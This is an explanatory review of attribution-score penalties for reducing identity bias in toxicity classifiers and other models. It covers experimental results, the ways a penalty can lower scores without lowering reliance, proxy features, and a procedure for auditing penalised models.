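Input × gradient L2, the explanation people found easiest to interpret, was one of the least helpful. Four of the six annotators said unsigned scores helped them more. With 48 comments, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the order of the top few methods is uncertain. The annotators never rated bias without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the scores added to their own reading of the comment.

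### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether average attribution could help a developer choose the version of a classifier with the lowest individual unfairness. They averaged the absolute sensitive-token attribution over a validation set (held-out comments used for choosing between models), ranked the models from lowest to highest, and compared this ranking with the models' individual unfairness on the test set. They ranked seven candidates each for BERT and RoBERTa, and four for each language model.

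The baseline ranked the models by individual unfairness measured directly on the validation set, which had 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. For the language models, this ranking matched the ranking on the test set perfectly. Some attribution scores sometimes did well, such as gradient L2 for race and religion on BERT, but none consistently matched the baseline.

The baseline has an advantage because it measures the same quantity on a smaller sample. Attribution scores also may not be comparable between models. Rescaling a model's embeddings, as described earlier, can cut its gradients to a tenth without changing any prediction, so the rescaled model would look ten times fairer. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that bias mitigation changes the attribution scores as well as the behaviour, so that the scores work for comparing comments within one model but not for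 comparing models.

The language models had the same weights in every version, so rescaling cannot explain their results, but a different prompt can still change the scores. Adding labelled examples, for instance, gives the model more tokens to attend to, which could lower the attention on "black" even if the word affects the answer as much as before.

Measuring individual unfairness directly is usually also cheaper than computing attribution scores, so there is little reason to use them for this purpose.

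Wang and colleagues tried to predict models' group disparity from attribution scores and from the disparity measured on the validation set, but neither ranked the models better than chance. Sampling error may explain much of this. If a validation set has 75 toxic comments about each of two groups and the model misses half of them, the difference between the groups' false negative rates has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Many of the differences between models are smaller than that.

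### Training with a penalty

The penalty experiments covered BERT and RoBERTa, trained for one type of bias at a time. The penalty was the average attribution on the sensitive tokens, with the L1 or L2 norm for the gradient methods. Wang and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and chose between them on validation comments by the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness, where fairness is 100 minus the unfairness:

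balance = 2 × accuracy × fairness / (accuracy + fairness)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Without a penalty, BERT had an accuracy of 78.97% on race and an individual unfairness of 3.64 points, giving a balance of 86.8. A model with no individual unfairness would have the same balance at an accuracy of 76.7%, so a developer following this rule would give up at most 2.3 points of accuracy to remove all individual unfairness. A developer willing to lose more accuracy for fairness would need a different rule.

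Occlusion needed much lower penalty strengths, between 0.002 and 0.01. Wang and colleagues say only that occlusion is sensitive to the strength. Such low values are surprising, because an occlusion score of 0.3 at a strength of 0.01 adds just 0.003 to the loss. A developer who used a strength that suited the other methods could easily make the penalty too strong.

The most consistent benefit was a smaller disparity in false negatives for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness fell for race, the disparity in accuracy fell for gender, and all three group disparities fell for religion. Most methods lost little or no accuracy. With the L1 penalty on the gradient, accuracy for gender rose while individual and group unfairness fell, except for the disparity in false positives.

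Wang and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of input × gradient and the attention-based methods, which gave the best overall balance across models, datasets and types of bias. Input × gradient may have an advantage over the plain gradient because the model cannot lower the penalty by rescaling its embeddings. The success of attention is more surprising, because a word can easily influence the prediction in ways its attention weight doesn't reflect. Penalising attention also makes attention scores much less reliable for detecting bias in the resulting model.

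These recommendations differ from the detection results. Absolute occlusion was the best detector on BERT but is awkward to train with. Input × gradient L2 was only a middling detector on BERT.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical case of the gradient methods. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for it on BERT for race, with unfairness in percentage points and accuracy in brackets. Each row uses the penalty strengths that gave the best balance for that row's measure.

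| Measure | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 (78.97%) | 3.34 (78.55%) | 3.42 (77.85%) |
| Disparity in false positives | 1.04 (78.97%) | 3.34 (78.55%) | 3.67 (77.71%) |
| Disparity in false negatives | 8.85 (78.97%) | 2.14 (77.98%) | 3.42 (77.85%) |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 (78.97%) | 2.98 (78.37%) | 2.90 (78.09%) |

The disparity in false negatives fell by more than half, and individual unfairness by about a fifth. The disparities in accuracy and false positives at least doubled, though from low starting points. The balance for individual unfairness was slightly worse than without a penalty (86.7 and 86.6, compared with 86.8), although Wang and colleagues describe it as good.

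Some of the figures may be copying errors. The disparity in accuracy equals the disparity in false positives for the L1 penalty and the disparity in false negatives for the L2 penalty, both to two decimal places. Equal accuracies would be natural if the same models were best in both rows, but disparities in different measures should rarely match.

### One model for several measures

For all their penalty results, Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each fairness measure, so the model with the smallest disparity in false negatives may not be the one with the lowest individual unfairness. With the L1 penalty on integrated gradients, for example, the accuracies reported for those two measures differ, so the results come from different models. A developer can deploy only one model, and the results don't show how well any single model does on every measure.

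Choosing a penalty strength by group disparity is also risky if validation disparity predicts test disparity no better than chance, as in the selection experiments. The drop in false negative disparity is probably real, because it appeared for every type of bias and for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the strength that does best in one run may do so largely by chance.

Another limitation is that the test comments came from the same source as the training comments. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared earlier methods for aligning a model's attribution scores with the words that people consider important. The methods had little effect on accuracy for test data from the training source but could greatly improve it for other datasets. If attribution penalties behave the same way, Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures may understate the penalties' value. A better test would use comments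 from a site where harmless comments mention identity groups more often than the training data did.

### Penalties and counterfactual data augmentation

A simpler method did better on individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues combined input × gradient penalties with changes to the training data and reported how much each combination improved on its component methods. From those differences, we can calculate the individual unfairness of each method alone, in percentage points.

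| Training | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Input × gradient L1 penalty | 1.47 | 0.55 |
| Input × gradient L2 penalty | 2.76 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation and L1 penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Augmentation alone did better on individual unfairness than either penalty alone, which is not very surprising because it trains the model on the same kind of swap that the metric uses. It did worse on some group disparities. The L2 penalty that Wang and colleagues recommend hardly helped with gender, where ordinary BERT already had an individual unfairness of about 0.66.

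The L1 penalty also brought individual unfairness close to zero when combined with balanced data. Balancing the groups and labels alone left it at 3.05 points for race, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.000. Combinations look promising, but the results do not include accuracy or group disparity. Readers can't judge the trade-off without accuracy, because a model that gave every comment the same toxicity score would also have an individual unfairness of zero.

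Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the same method's results can evidently vary by about a point between runs. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, individual unfairness for race was 3.17 points for ordinary BERT and 4.43 after balancing the groups and labels. In the test of integrated gradients, the figures were 3.64 and 3.05. Augmentation's lead over the L2 penalty for race is larger than this variation, but its lead over both penalties for gender is not.

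### Penalty strength and explanations of legal decisions

A penalty can also affect fairness and the quality of explanations differently. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in a case. They used 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

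Their penalty acts on the model's internal representations of words, not on attribution scores. It draws on a theory from psychology that people stereotype groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. The training loss includes a term for pairs of opposites along these dimensions:

penalty = average of max(0, cos(h₁, h₂) + 0.5)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the representations of the two words, and cos is their cosine similarity. The term is zero only if the similarity is −0.5 or lower, so training makes the representations of opposites less similar.

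The penalty did not make predictions more equal. El Kacemi and colleagues compared how often the model predicted a violation in cases with and without certain ethnic or minority terms. The average gap was 0.119 without the penalty and 0.120 to 0.121 at the four strengths they tried. For gender, the gap was 0.149 without the penalty and 0.152 to 0.159 with it. They say that no strength reduced disparity, which is true of this measure. A second measure, based on error rates, was slightly lower for gender at every strength, but the change was within the variation between runs.

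Explanations became less faithful when measured by keeping the 5% of tokens with the highest KernelSHAP scores, masking the rest and recording how far the predicted probability moved. The average shift rose from 0.128 to 0.170, and it rose in all five training runs. Pairing the same words at random had almost the same effect, so the change had little to do with stereotypes.

The test may also have little to do with explanations and mostly measure how each model reacts to a document full of masks, a problem that El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge. If the scores identified the important tokens, keeping more of them should bring the prediction closer to the original. But without the penalty, the prediction shifted by 0.129 when they kept 1% of the tokens and by 0.128 when they kept 10%. With the penalty, the shift grew from 0.160 to 0.180.

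They examined how faithfulness varies with penalty strength in only one training run. The shift in faithfulness fell slightly at low strengths, then rose, and was largest at 0.5, the highest strength. A stronger penalty may therefore damage explanations more, but one run is weak evidence for this pattern. The finding also may not apply to attribution penalties, which change the scores directly.

### Large language models

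Wang and colleagues did not train any of their language models with a penalty. The best mitigation they found for these models was an instruction not to rely on stereotypes or biases. It lowered individual unfairness for every model, type of bias and dataset. On Civil Comments, Qwen3-4B's individual unfairness fell from 2.55 to 2.02 points for race and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion, and its accuracy rose slightly. Adding labelled examples to the prompt increased its individual unfairness.

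The experiments left out models that reason before answering, because their predictions depend mainly on the intermediate steps rather than directly on the comment. Many current models work this way. Such a model could restate the group in its reasoning and base its answer on that, so a score for the word "Muslim" in the original comment may miss most of the word's influence.

Recent work on language models often applies attribution to neurons, the individual units inside the network, instead of words. It aims mainly at stereotypes in generated text and answers to questions, not at toxicity detection. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), integrated gradients measures how much each neuron contributes to a bias measure B:

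score = h × ∫₀¹ [∂B(αh) / ∂h] dα

Here h is the neuron's activity, and α scales it from zero to its actual value. In one version, the model predicts a person's group from a description such as "sensitive", and B is high when the prediction is confident. In the other, B is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's outputs for different groups. Lin and colleagues then fix the highest-scoring neurons just before the output layer at a constant value, without retraining the model or changing the prompt.

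The second version cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices from 25.3 to 1.0 percentage points on a test of which pronoun the model links to an occupation. On questions where the text doesn't give enough information to answer, the share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 54.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy on questions with enough information fell from 91.2% to 89.0%, a smaller drop than with most of the prompts that made the model more cautious. However, on another benchmark, where 50% means no preference for stereotypes, the gender score fell only from 77.3% to 69.8%.

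Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, argue against suppressing neurons, because the same neurons may also support unrelated abilities. Their method uses integrated gradients to find neurons that help the model answer questions about bias, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and then multiplies the activity of those neurons whenever the model runs. The method needed only 45 yes-or-no questions. Of the eight methods they compared, it had the best average rank on bias benchmarks, and the model lost little general ability.

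Whether suppression does much harm probably depends on the model and on which neurons the method selects. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) found that suppressing small sets of stereotype-linked neurons had minimal effect on software engineering tasks. But in Lin and colleagues' tests, an older suppression method cut the share of meaningful completions that Llama 3.2 3B preferred on gender items from 97.7% to 66.4%.

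## When the score falls and the reliance stays

An attribution penalty acts on a score, but its purpose is to reduce the model's reliance on a word. The argument that it does so has three premises:

- *The score tracks reliance.* In an ordinary model, the words with high scores are the ones the output depends on.
- *It still tracks reliance after training has lowered it.* A low score means the same thing in a penalised model as in an ordinary one.
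- *Training has no cheaper way to lower it.* The easiest change that reduces the score also reduces the reliance.

Whether a score tracks reliance in an ordinary model depends on the method. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some scores detected unfair predictions well and others hardly at all. But even a good result is weak evidence about a penalised model, because it comes from a model that was not trained to lower its score.

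### Cheaper ways to lower a score

If an identity word helps to predict the labels, keeping its influence lowers the task loss. The total loss is then lowest when the attribution score falls and the influence stays. Most attribution methods allow this. Information about a word can bypass a penalty on top-layer attention by passing through other positions, and a plain gradient can be zero at a word that accounts for the whole output.

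Integrated gradients has a less obvious loophole. Let g run from 0 to 1 as the word "gay" goes from absent to fully present, let a do the same for the rest of the comment, and suppose that the toxicity logit is

f = g × (3a² − 1)

With everything present, f is 2. Removing the word lowers it to 0, so the word's occlusion score is 2. Integrated gradients moves a and g from 0 to 1 together. Along this path, the gradient for the word is 3a² − 1, which is negative until a reaches about 0.58 and positive afterwards. The negative and positive contributions cancel exactly, so the word scores 0 and the rest of the comment gets the full 2. The points along the path are blends of embeddings that never occur in real comments, so the model can behave strangely there without losing accuracy. This example proves that the loophole exists, but not that training produces models that use it.

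Occlusion is harder to bypass, because masking a word in the input removes every way it can affect the output. But the score is the difference between two outputs, and training can change either of them. Suppose a model gives "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.9 and "I am" followed by padding 0.1. Raising the second output to 0.9 reduces the occlusion score to zero without reducing accuracy, because no labelled comment has padding in the middle. The model would still call "I am gay" toxic and "I am tired" harmless. Kennedy and colleagues' occlusion penalty more than halved the false alarms on news articles, so training there cannot have lowered the score mainly by changing the outputs for masked inputs.

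When Fel and colleagues penalised a fixed internal feature of an image classifier, the classifier found an easier way to lower the penalty, which was to move information about the background to where the penalty did not apply. Updating the feature during training largely prevented this.

### Attention that matches human reasons

The best evidence on text comes from sentiment analysis. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned a long-text version of RoBERTa on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. They added the average absolute difference between scores and human rationales to the loss, to pull the scores towards the rationales rather than towards zero. They trained with scores from top-layer attention, attention rollout and input × gradient in turn, then examined the models with other methods, including DecompX.

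They trained in two ways. Joint training added the explanation loss at a strength between 0.6 and 1.4, chosen to keep the classification loss low. Constrained training instead solved

minimise the task loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

where b is close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the explanation loss alone.

The table gives averages over 15 runs. Agreement is the percentage chance that a rationale word scores higher than another word, so random scores would give 50. F1 is measured on test sentences from the same source as the training data.

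| Training | Agreement: attention | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: input × gradient | Agreement: DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 |
| Input × gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
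| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 |

Joint training on attention raised attention's agreement with human rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, while DecompX's agreement rose only from 57.5 to 57.8. Someone who looked only at attention would conclude that the model had learned to use the words people use. Forcing the explanation loss lower raised attention's agreement further but still did not change DecompX's. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer and found that attention had come to resemble the rationales only in the top layer, the one they had trained.

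Rollout, by contrast, hardly changed under joint training, because the settings that kept the classification loss low left the explanation loss at twice its minimum. Forcing the explanation loss down raised DecompX to 81.3, so the model apparently came to rely more on the rationale words. But F1 fell by more than three points, about 14 times the standard error of the difference, and it also fell on all four sets of reviews from other sources.

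Input × gradient, which Wang and colleagues recommend for penalties, gave an intermediate result. Under constrained training, agreement rose by 31 points when measured with input × gradient itself and by 7 when measured with DecompX. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the model probably changed less than the penalised score indicates.

These conclusions depend on DecompX being a good measure of reliance. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by masking high-scoring words and found DecompX among the most faithful methods, but they tested only ordinary models. Agreement with rationales is also a coarse measure, since it can stay the same when a model shifts its reliance from one rationale word to another. So the researchers also compared whole rankings of words. Under attention guidance, the other methods' rankings for the guided and ordinary models were about as similar as their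 rankings for two ordinary models trained from different random starts.

The score for one method, ALTI, did rise with joint attention training, from 59.0 to 64.5. ALTI combines attention weights with the size of the vectors they multiply and traces both through the layers. Ferreira and colleagues consider the increase small. Since ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention, some increase is likely even if the model uses the same words as before.

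Joint attention training also improved average F1 on the reviews from other sources, for example from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. The models that improved had not changed their reliance much, and the models that had changed it did worse. These results do not fit earlier researchers' explanation that such gains come from the model relying more on sensible words.

Applying these findings to identity words is an inference, because the experiments used one pretrained model and one task, and they set a target for every word in a sentence, while an identity penalty usually concerns one or two. A classifier may lose much less accuracy by giving up a couple of words than by relying mainly on rationales, but its use of those words may also be easier to hide. Attention penalties can evidently do some good, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the sentiment results suggest that the fall in attention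 overstates the benefit.

### Whether scores still reveal bias after a penalty

Wang and colleagues tested identity words directly. They recalculated each attribution method's fairness correlation in BERT models they had penalised to reduce race bias, and compared it with the correlation in ordinary BERT. If a penalty had only hidden the model's reliance on identity words, high attribution scores should no longer correspond to comments with high individual unfairness.

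Attention became much worse at detecting bias, particularly in models trained with attention penalties. Integrated gradients became worse in models trained with gradient penalties. Occlusion and the L2 norms of the gradient, input × gradient and DeepLift changed little, and sometimes improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods can still detect biased predictions after a penalty.

Integrated gradients has theoretical advantages, so its decline, even as an L2 norm, is somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that integrated gradients, unlike occlusion, uses artificial blends of the baseline and the comment, and a penalty can change the model's behaviour on those blends.

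Occlusion kept working on the same models, so the lower correlations cannot be mainly because the penalties left less unfairness to detect. The correlation for the mean of the plain gradient also changed little, but it was already so low in ordinary BERT that it had almost no room to fall.

A correlation measures how well scores rank comments, regardless of the scores' size. Suppose three comments have an individual unfairness of 1, 3 and 5 points and attribution scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If a penalty divides the scores by 100 and leaves the unfairness unchanged, the correlation is still perfect. An auditor who ranked the comments by score would find the worst one, but an auditor who saw that every score was below 0.01 might decide that the model was fair. Other researchers have shown that developers can deliberately train models to use sensitive features without this showing in the scores.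 Wang and colleagues attribute their more encouraging result to comparing scores with unfairness instead of looking only at the scores' size.

The test covered only BERT and race, and only models chosen for low individual unfairness. It supports using occlusion to find a penalised model's most biased predictions, but it does not show that a low average score means low reliance.

### Flat only at the training examples

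A penalty can also work on the training texts and fail elsewhere. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the label should depend only on the horizontal position. They penalised the gradient in the vertical direction. The resulting class boundary was almost vertical next to each training point but curved in between, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted label. A strong penalty on the size of all the network's weights straightened the boundary, but such smoothing also makes it harder to learn from the features that matter.

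They support this with a theorem about Gaussian processes, a type of model that is easier to analyse than a neural network. Even if the gradient for an irrelevant feature is exactly zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output. The possible change grows with r, a measure of how sharply the fitted functions vary, so it is sure to be small only when those functions are very smooth.

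Their alternative is to train on altered inputs:

loss = task loss on x + α × highest task loss on x with its irrelevant features changed

The maximum covers all changes up to a chosen size. For this kind of training they prove an upper limit:

change in output ≤ 2 × C × r × δ × F

Here δ is the largest change in the irrelevant feature, F is the largest output, and C is the greatest distance from any input to one that the model handles well. Better training reduces C, so the limit can be small even if the functions are not smooth.

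The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group of images, averaged over three runs. The irrelevant features were a coloured decoy next to a handwritten digit, the background of a leaf, and a patch beside a skin lesion.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Altered inputs | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
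| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Altered inputs did better than the gradient penalty on all three tasks. Combining the two was best on two of them, with a large gain on digits. Heo and colleagues examined the gradients to find out why. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large, with another version of altered-input training, yet the two models had similar worst-group accuracy (46.2% and 47.6%). The penalty had also reduced the gradient on the digit. As a fraction of the digit's gradient, the decoy's gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with altered inputs. A tiny attribution score may therefore mean only that the model has become less sensitive to everything.

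Training on altered inputs can also work poorly when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D irrelevant features that each reveal the answer and one relevant feature that reveals it with some noise. After training with random changes to the irrelevant features, the weight on the relevant feature is K / (K + D), where K is higher when the noise is lower. If K is 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90, because random changes to so many features average out. A word's embedding has hundreds of entries, so small random changes to it could fail in the same way. Masking or replacing the word should avoid this because it changes all the entries together.

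Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the neighbourhood of each example:

loss = task loss + λ × largest gradient on the irrelevant features near x

"Near x" means any input that differs from x only by a small change to those same features. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so one version approximates it with a few gradient steps.

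They also tested on text, using film reviews with a planted clue to the label. Ordinary training gave 50.0% average accuracy across groups and 0.1% on the worst group, so the model had relied on the clue almost completely. The plain gradient penalty raised these figures to 71.4% and 64.7%, and the search version raised them to 86.8% and 83.0%. The worst-group figures varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20 and 12 points. The averages varied by only two or three points, so they are better evidence that the plain penalty left some of the reliance in place. An identity word is a subtler clue than a planted one, and its meaning depends on the context, so the gain may not be as large for identity words.

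Ghitu and colleagues also estimated how much the gradient on irrelevant features could vary near each image. With the plain penalty, the estimate fell only from 6,700 to 5,800 on altered skin images and rose from 4,000 to 4,500 on the leaves. These figures are upper limits and may be far too high, so they do not prove that the gradients were unstable. But they also do not show that a gradient that is small at one image stays small nearby.

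### Better scores without better predictions

Medical images offer a test of whether improved attribution goes with improved predictions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one camera view, while in the test set 90% came from the other. A network that relied on the view would therefore do worse than chance.

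Experts had drawn boxes around the relevant parts of the lungs. Viviano and colleagues penalised gradients outside the boxes, using gradients of either the difference between the class scores or Ross and colleagues' sum of log probabilities. A third penalty, which used no attribution, reduced the difference between the network's internal representations of an X-ray and of a copy with everything outside the boxes scrambled.

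They then measured how closely three kinds of attribution score overlapped with the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training | AUC | Overlap: gradient | Overlap: integrated gradients | Overlap: occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty, class scores | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty, log probabilities | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
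| Representation penalty | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The representation penalty gave by far the best predictions, but its attribution scores matched the boxes less well than the ordinary network's. The gradient penalty on the class scores gave the best overlap with the boxes, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. It still removed much of the reliance on the view, since 0.49 is a large improvement on 0.20 when the shortcut predicts the wrong class.

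On a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources, the same two penalties improved both predictions and overlap. But training on images with scrambled edges raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.77 while the gradient's overlap barely changed (0.38 compared with 0.40). In an artificial task with a shortcut in the corner of each image, better attribution went with better predictions. Viviano and colleagues conclude that this relationship is weak in real data, and they doubt that attribution maps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

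The scores may still have been right about reliance, because the view also changes how the lungs look, and a network could use it without looking outside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove misleading features inside the marked region, that their samples were small, and that the training and test data differed greatly. Identity words are also much easier to locate than the signs of a disease. The advice to judge a penalty by how the model behaves on new data, rather than by where its attribution scores are high, still applies to text.

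### Checking a penalised model

A developer can check a penalised classifier without relying on the score that training has lowered.

1. Set aside comments that training did not use. Include harmless mentions of each group and some identity words that were not on the penalised list.
2. Score the comments with a method from a different family. Occlusion suits a model trained with an attention or gradient penalty, and the L2 norm of the gradient suits one trained with an occlusion penalty.
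3. Replace the sensitive tokens with another group's and record the absolute change in toxicity probability, |f(x) − f(x′)|. With three or more groups, do this for each pair instead of averaging the groups first.
4. Where the sentence still makes sense, replace the identity word with a word that names no group, such as "tired" in "I am gay".
5. Run the same tests on an ordinary model, train both models several times, and compare their accuracy too.

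Step 4 catches the occlusion loophole described above, in which the model treats the masked text as toxic. It also catches a model that scores every group equally but too high.

Suppose an ordinary model gives "My neighbour is gay" a toxicity score of 0.70 and "My neighbour is straight" 0.20. After training with an attention penalty, the attention on "gay" drops from 0.60 to 0.02, and the two sentences score 0.62 and 0.22. The attention has fallen by 97%, but the gap between the scores has fallen by only 20%, from 0.50 to 0.40, so the model has kept most of its reliance on the word.

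Occlusion is useful in step 2 because its scores are changes in the output, so a developer can compare them between models. Rescaling can distort gradients, so they are better for ranking comments within one model, which lets a person read the worst cases. If both occlusion scores in a pair are small and the masked texts are identical, the bound given earlier guarantees that swapping the groups changes the output little, whichever method the training penalty used.

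Someone also has to judge which swaps produce asymmetric counterfactuals, as with "That's so gay", and remove them or count them separately. For very confident predictions, the developer should record the change in the logit as well as the change in probability. A fall in the logit from 8 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993, but the same dependence on the word could change the decision on a less clear-cut comment.

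## When the model ignores the word and its decisions are still unfair

Suppose a penalised classifier passes the checks just described, so replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" or with a word that names no group hardly changes its output. It can still make more mistakes on comments about one group than on comments about another. It may rely on proxies, which are other words that carry information about the group without naming it. Even without proxies, abuse of one group may be harder to recognise than abuse of another.

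### How the weight moves to a proxy

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain proxies with an invented example about loans. A clerk who discriminates by race sets interest rates by the rule

rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

Here β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z represents race, positive for white applicants and negative for others. Another variable, x₂, describes the applicant's zip code and is higher for wealthier neighbourhoods. The clerk ignores x₂, but its correlation with race is r.

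A model trained on the clerk's decisions learns this rule exactly if the data include race. If the bank deletes race first, the model learns

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

The model uses the neighbourhood as a substitute for race. Let race be z and neighbourhood be x₂, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. If salary is unrelated to either, the average squared error of replacing z with b·x₂ is 1 − 2br + b², which is lowest at b = r.

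Suppose r is 0.8, and half the applicants are white (z = 1) and half are not (z = −1). The clerk charges non-white applicants 2 points more on average. The average of x₂ is 0.8 for white applicants and −0.8 for non-white applicants, so the model charges non-white applicants 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 points more. Deleting race removes only 36% of the gap. The model also charges white applicants more if they live in poor neighbourhoods, which the clerk did not do.

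An attribution penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the bank keeps race in the data but adds λw² to the squared error, where w is the size of the weight on race and v the size of the weight on neighbourhood. The best weights are then

w = (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + λ)

v = r(1 − w)

At a penalty strength of 1, the weight on race falls from 1 to 0.50 if there is no proxy. If neighbourhood is a proxy for race (r = 0.8), the weight on race falls to 0.26, while the weight on neighbourhood rises from 0 to 0.59. The penalty lowers the attribution score further when a proxy is available because the model loses less accuracy when its weight on race shrinks, so a score that falls easily is not a good sign in itself.

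Grabowicz and colleagues' remedy is to train the model with race included and remove its influence afterwards. For each applicant, they average the model's outputs over the possible values of race, weighted by how common each value is:

adjusted rate = Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

In the example this gives β₀ − x₁, with no weight on the neighbourhood. Race was available during training, so the model did not learn to use the neighbourhood as a substitute for it.

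Grabowicz and colleagues tested averaging on simple logistic models. In simulated data with discriminatory decisions, deleting the protected attribute made a correlated feature more influential as the correlation rose. Averaging kept that feature's influence steady and left a smaller gap than deletion did between the groups' rates of positive decisions. On real data about reoffending, credit risk and income, most of the other fairness methods they tried produced smaller gaps than averaging. They object that those methods either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of the features correlated with it, and that some were much less accurate. The comparison of influences favours averaging, though, because it was designed to keep them unchanged.

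The remedy also assumes that the other features are acceptable. If employers have underpaid some applicants because of their race, a loan decision that uses salary will reflect that discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues say that in this case the bank should first correct the salaries.

For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent would be to train normally and then average the scores of a comment and its counterfactual texts. Every version would get the same score, and training would add no pressure to move weight to proxies. But many comments about Muslims don't contain the word "Muslim", so ordinary training may already have taught the classifier to rely on related words. Averaging would also fail for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay".

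### Proxies and biased labels

Proxies do the most damage when the training labels are biased. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models that never received the protected attribute. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, left the test labels unchanged, and measured how much the share of actual positives that the model found differed between the groups.

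They measured how strong the proxies were by training another model to predict the group from the remaining features. Its AUC would be 0.5 if those features carried no information about the group and 1 if they revealed it completely. The table gives results for four of their datasets.

| Task and group | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, labels unchanged | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, 80% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
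| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The models reproduced the bias in the labels almost as if the group had been an input when the proxies were strong, but the changed labels made little difference to the gap when the proxies were weak. Because these datasets differ in many other ways, Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features most correlated with the group, one at a time. The same label changes then did less harm.

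None of these tasks involved text, but the measure of proxy strength is easy to adapt. A developer can delete the sensitive tokens from a set of comments and train a classifier to predict which group each comment mentions. If its predictions are accurate, the toxicity classifier will still have plenty of proxies to use when it is penalised for relying on the sensitive tokens.

### From "Muslim" to "quran"

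*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, an anonymous submission to a language-processing conference, applies a similar idea to attention. Its example of the problem, which is an illustration and not a measured result, is a sentence saying that people who bomb are not always followers of the "quran". A classifier trained not to rely on "Muslim" still labels the sentence hate speech because its attention is on "quran" instead of "not" and "always".

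The method looks for such words without a list:

1. Train a helper model to predict the group from the text.
2. Add up the attention each word receives over all layers and heads, in both the helper and the main classifier. (The printed formula adds up the attention each word gives, which is the same for every word, so the indices are presumably reversed.)
3. Take the top k% of words from each model and divide the number of words on both lists by the number on either list.
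4. Repeat for different values of k and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

A large area means that the classifier attends to the same words as a model whose only task is to identify the group. To reduce this overlap, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × cos(A, A′)²

A and A′ are the attention matrices of the classifier and the helper, and cos is their cosine similarity. The experiments used a penalty strength of 200 and combined this penalty with an adversary trained to infer the group from the classifier's predictions.

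The table gives results for toxic comments about men or women and for book reviews by men or women. The outcome gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of comments that the classifier labels toxic, or of reviews that it labels positive.

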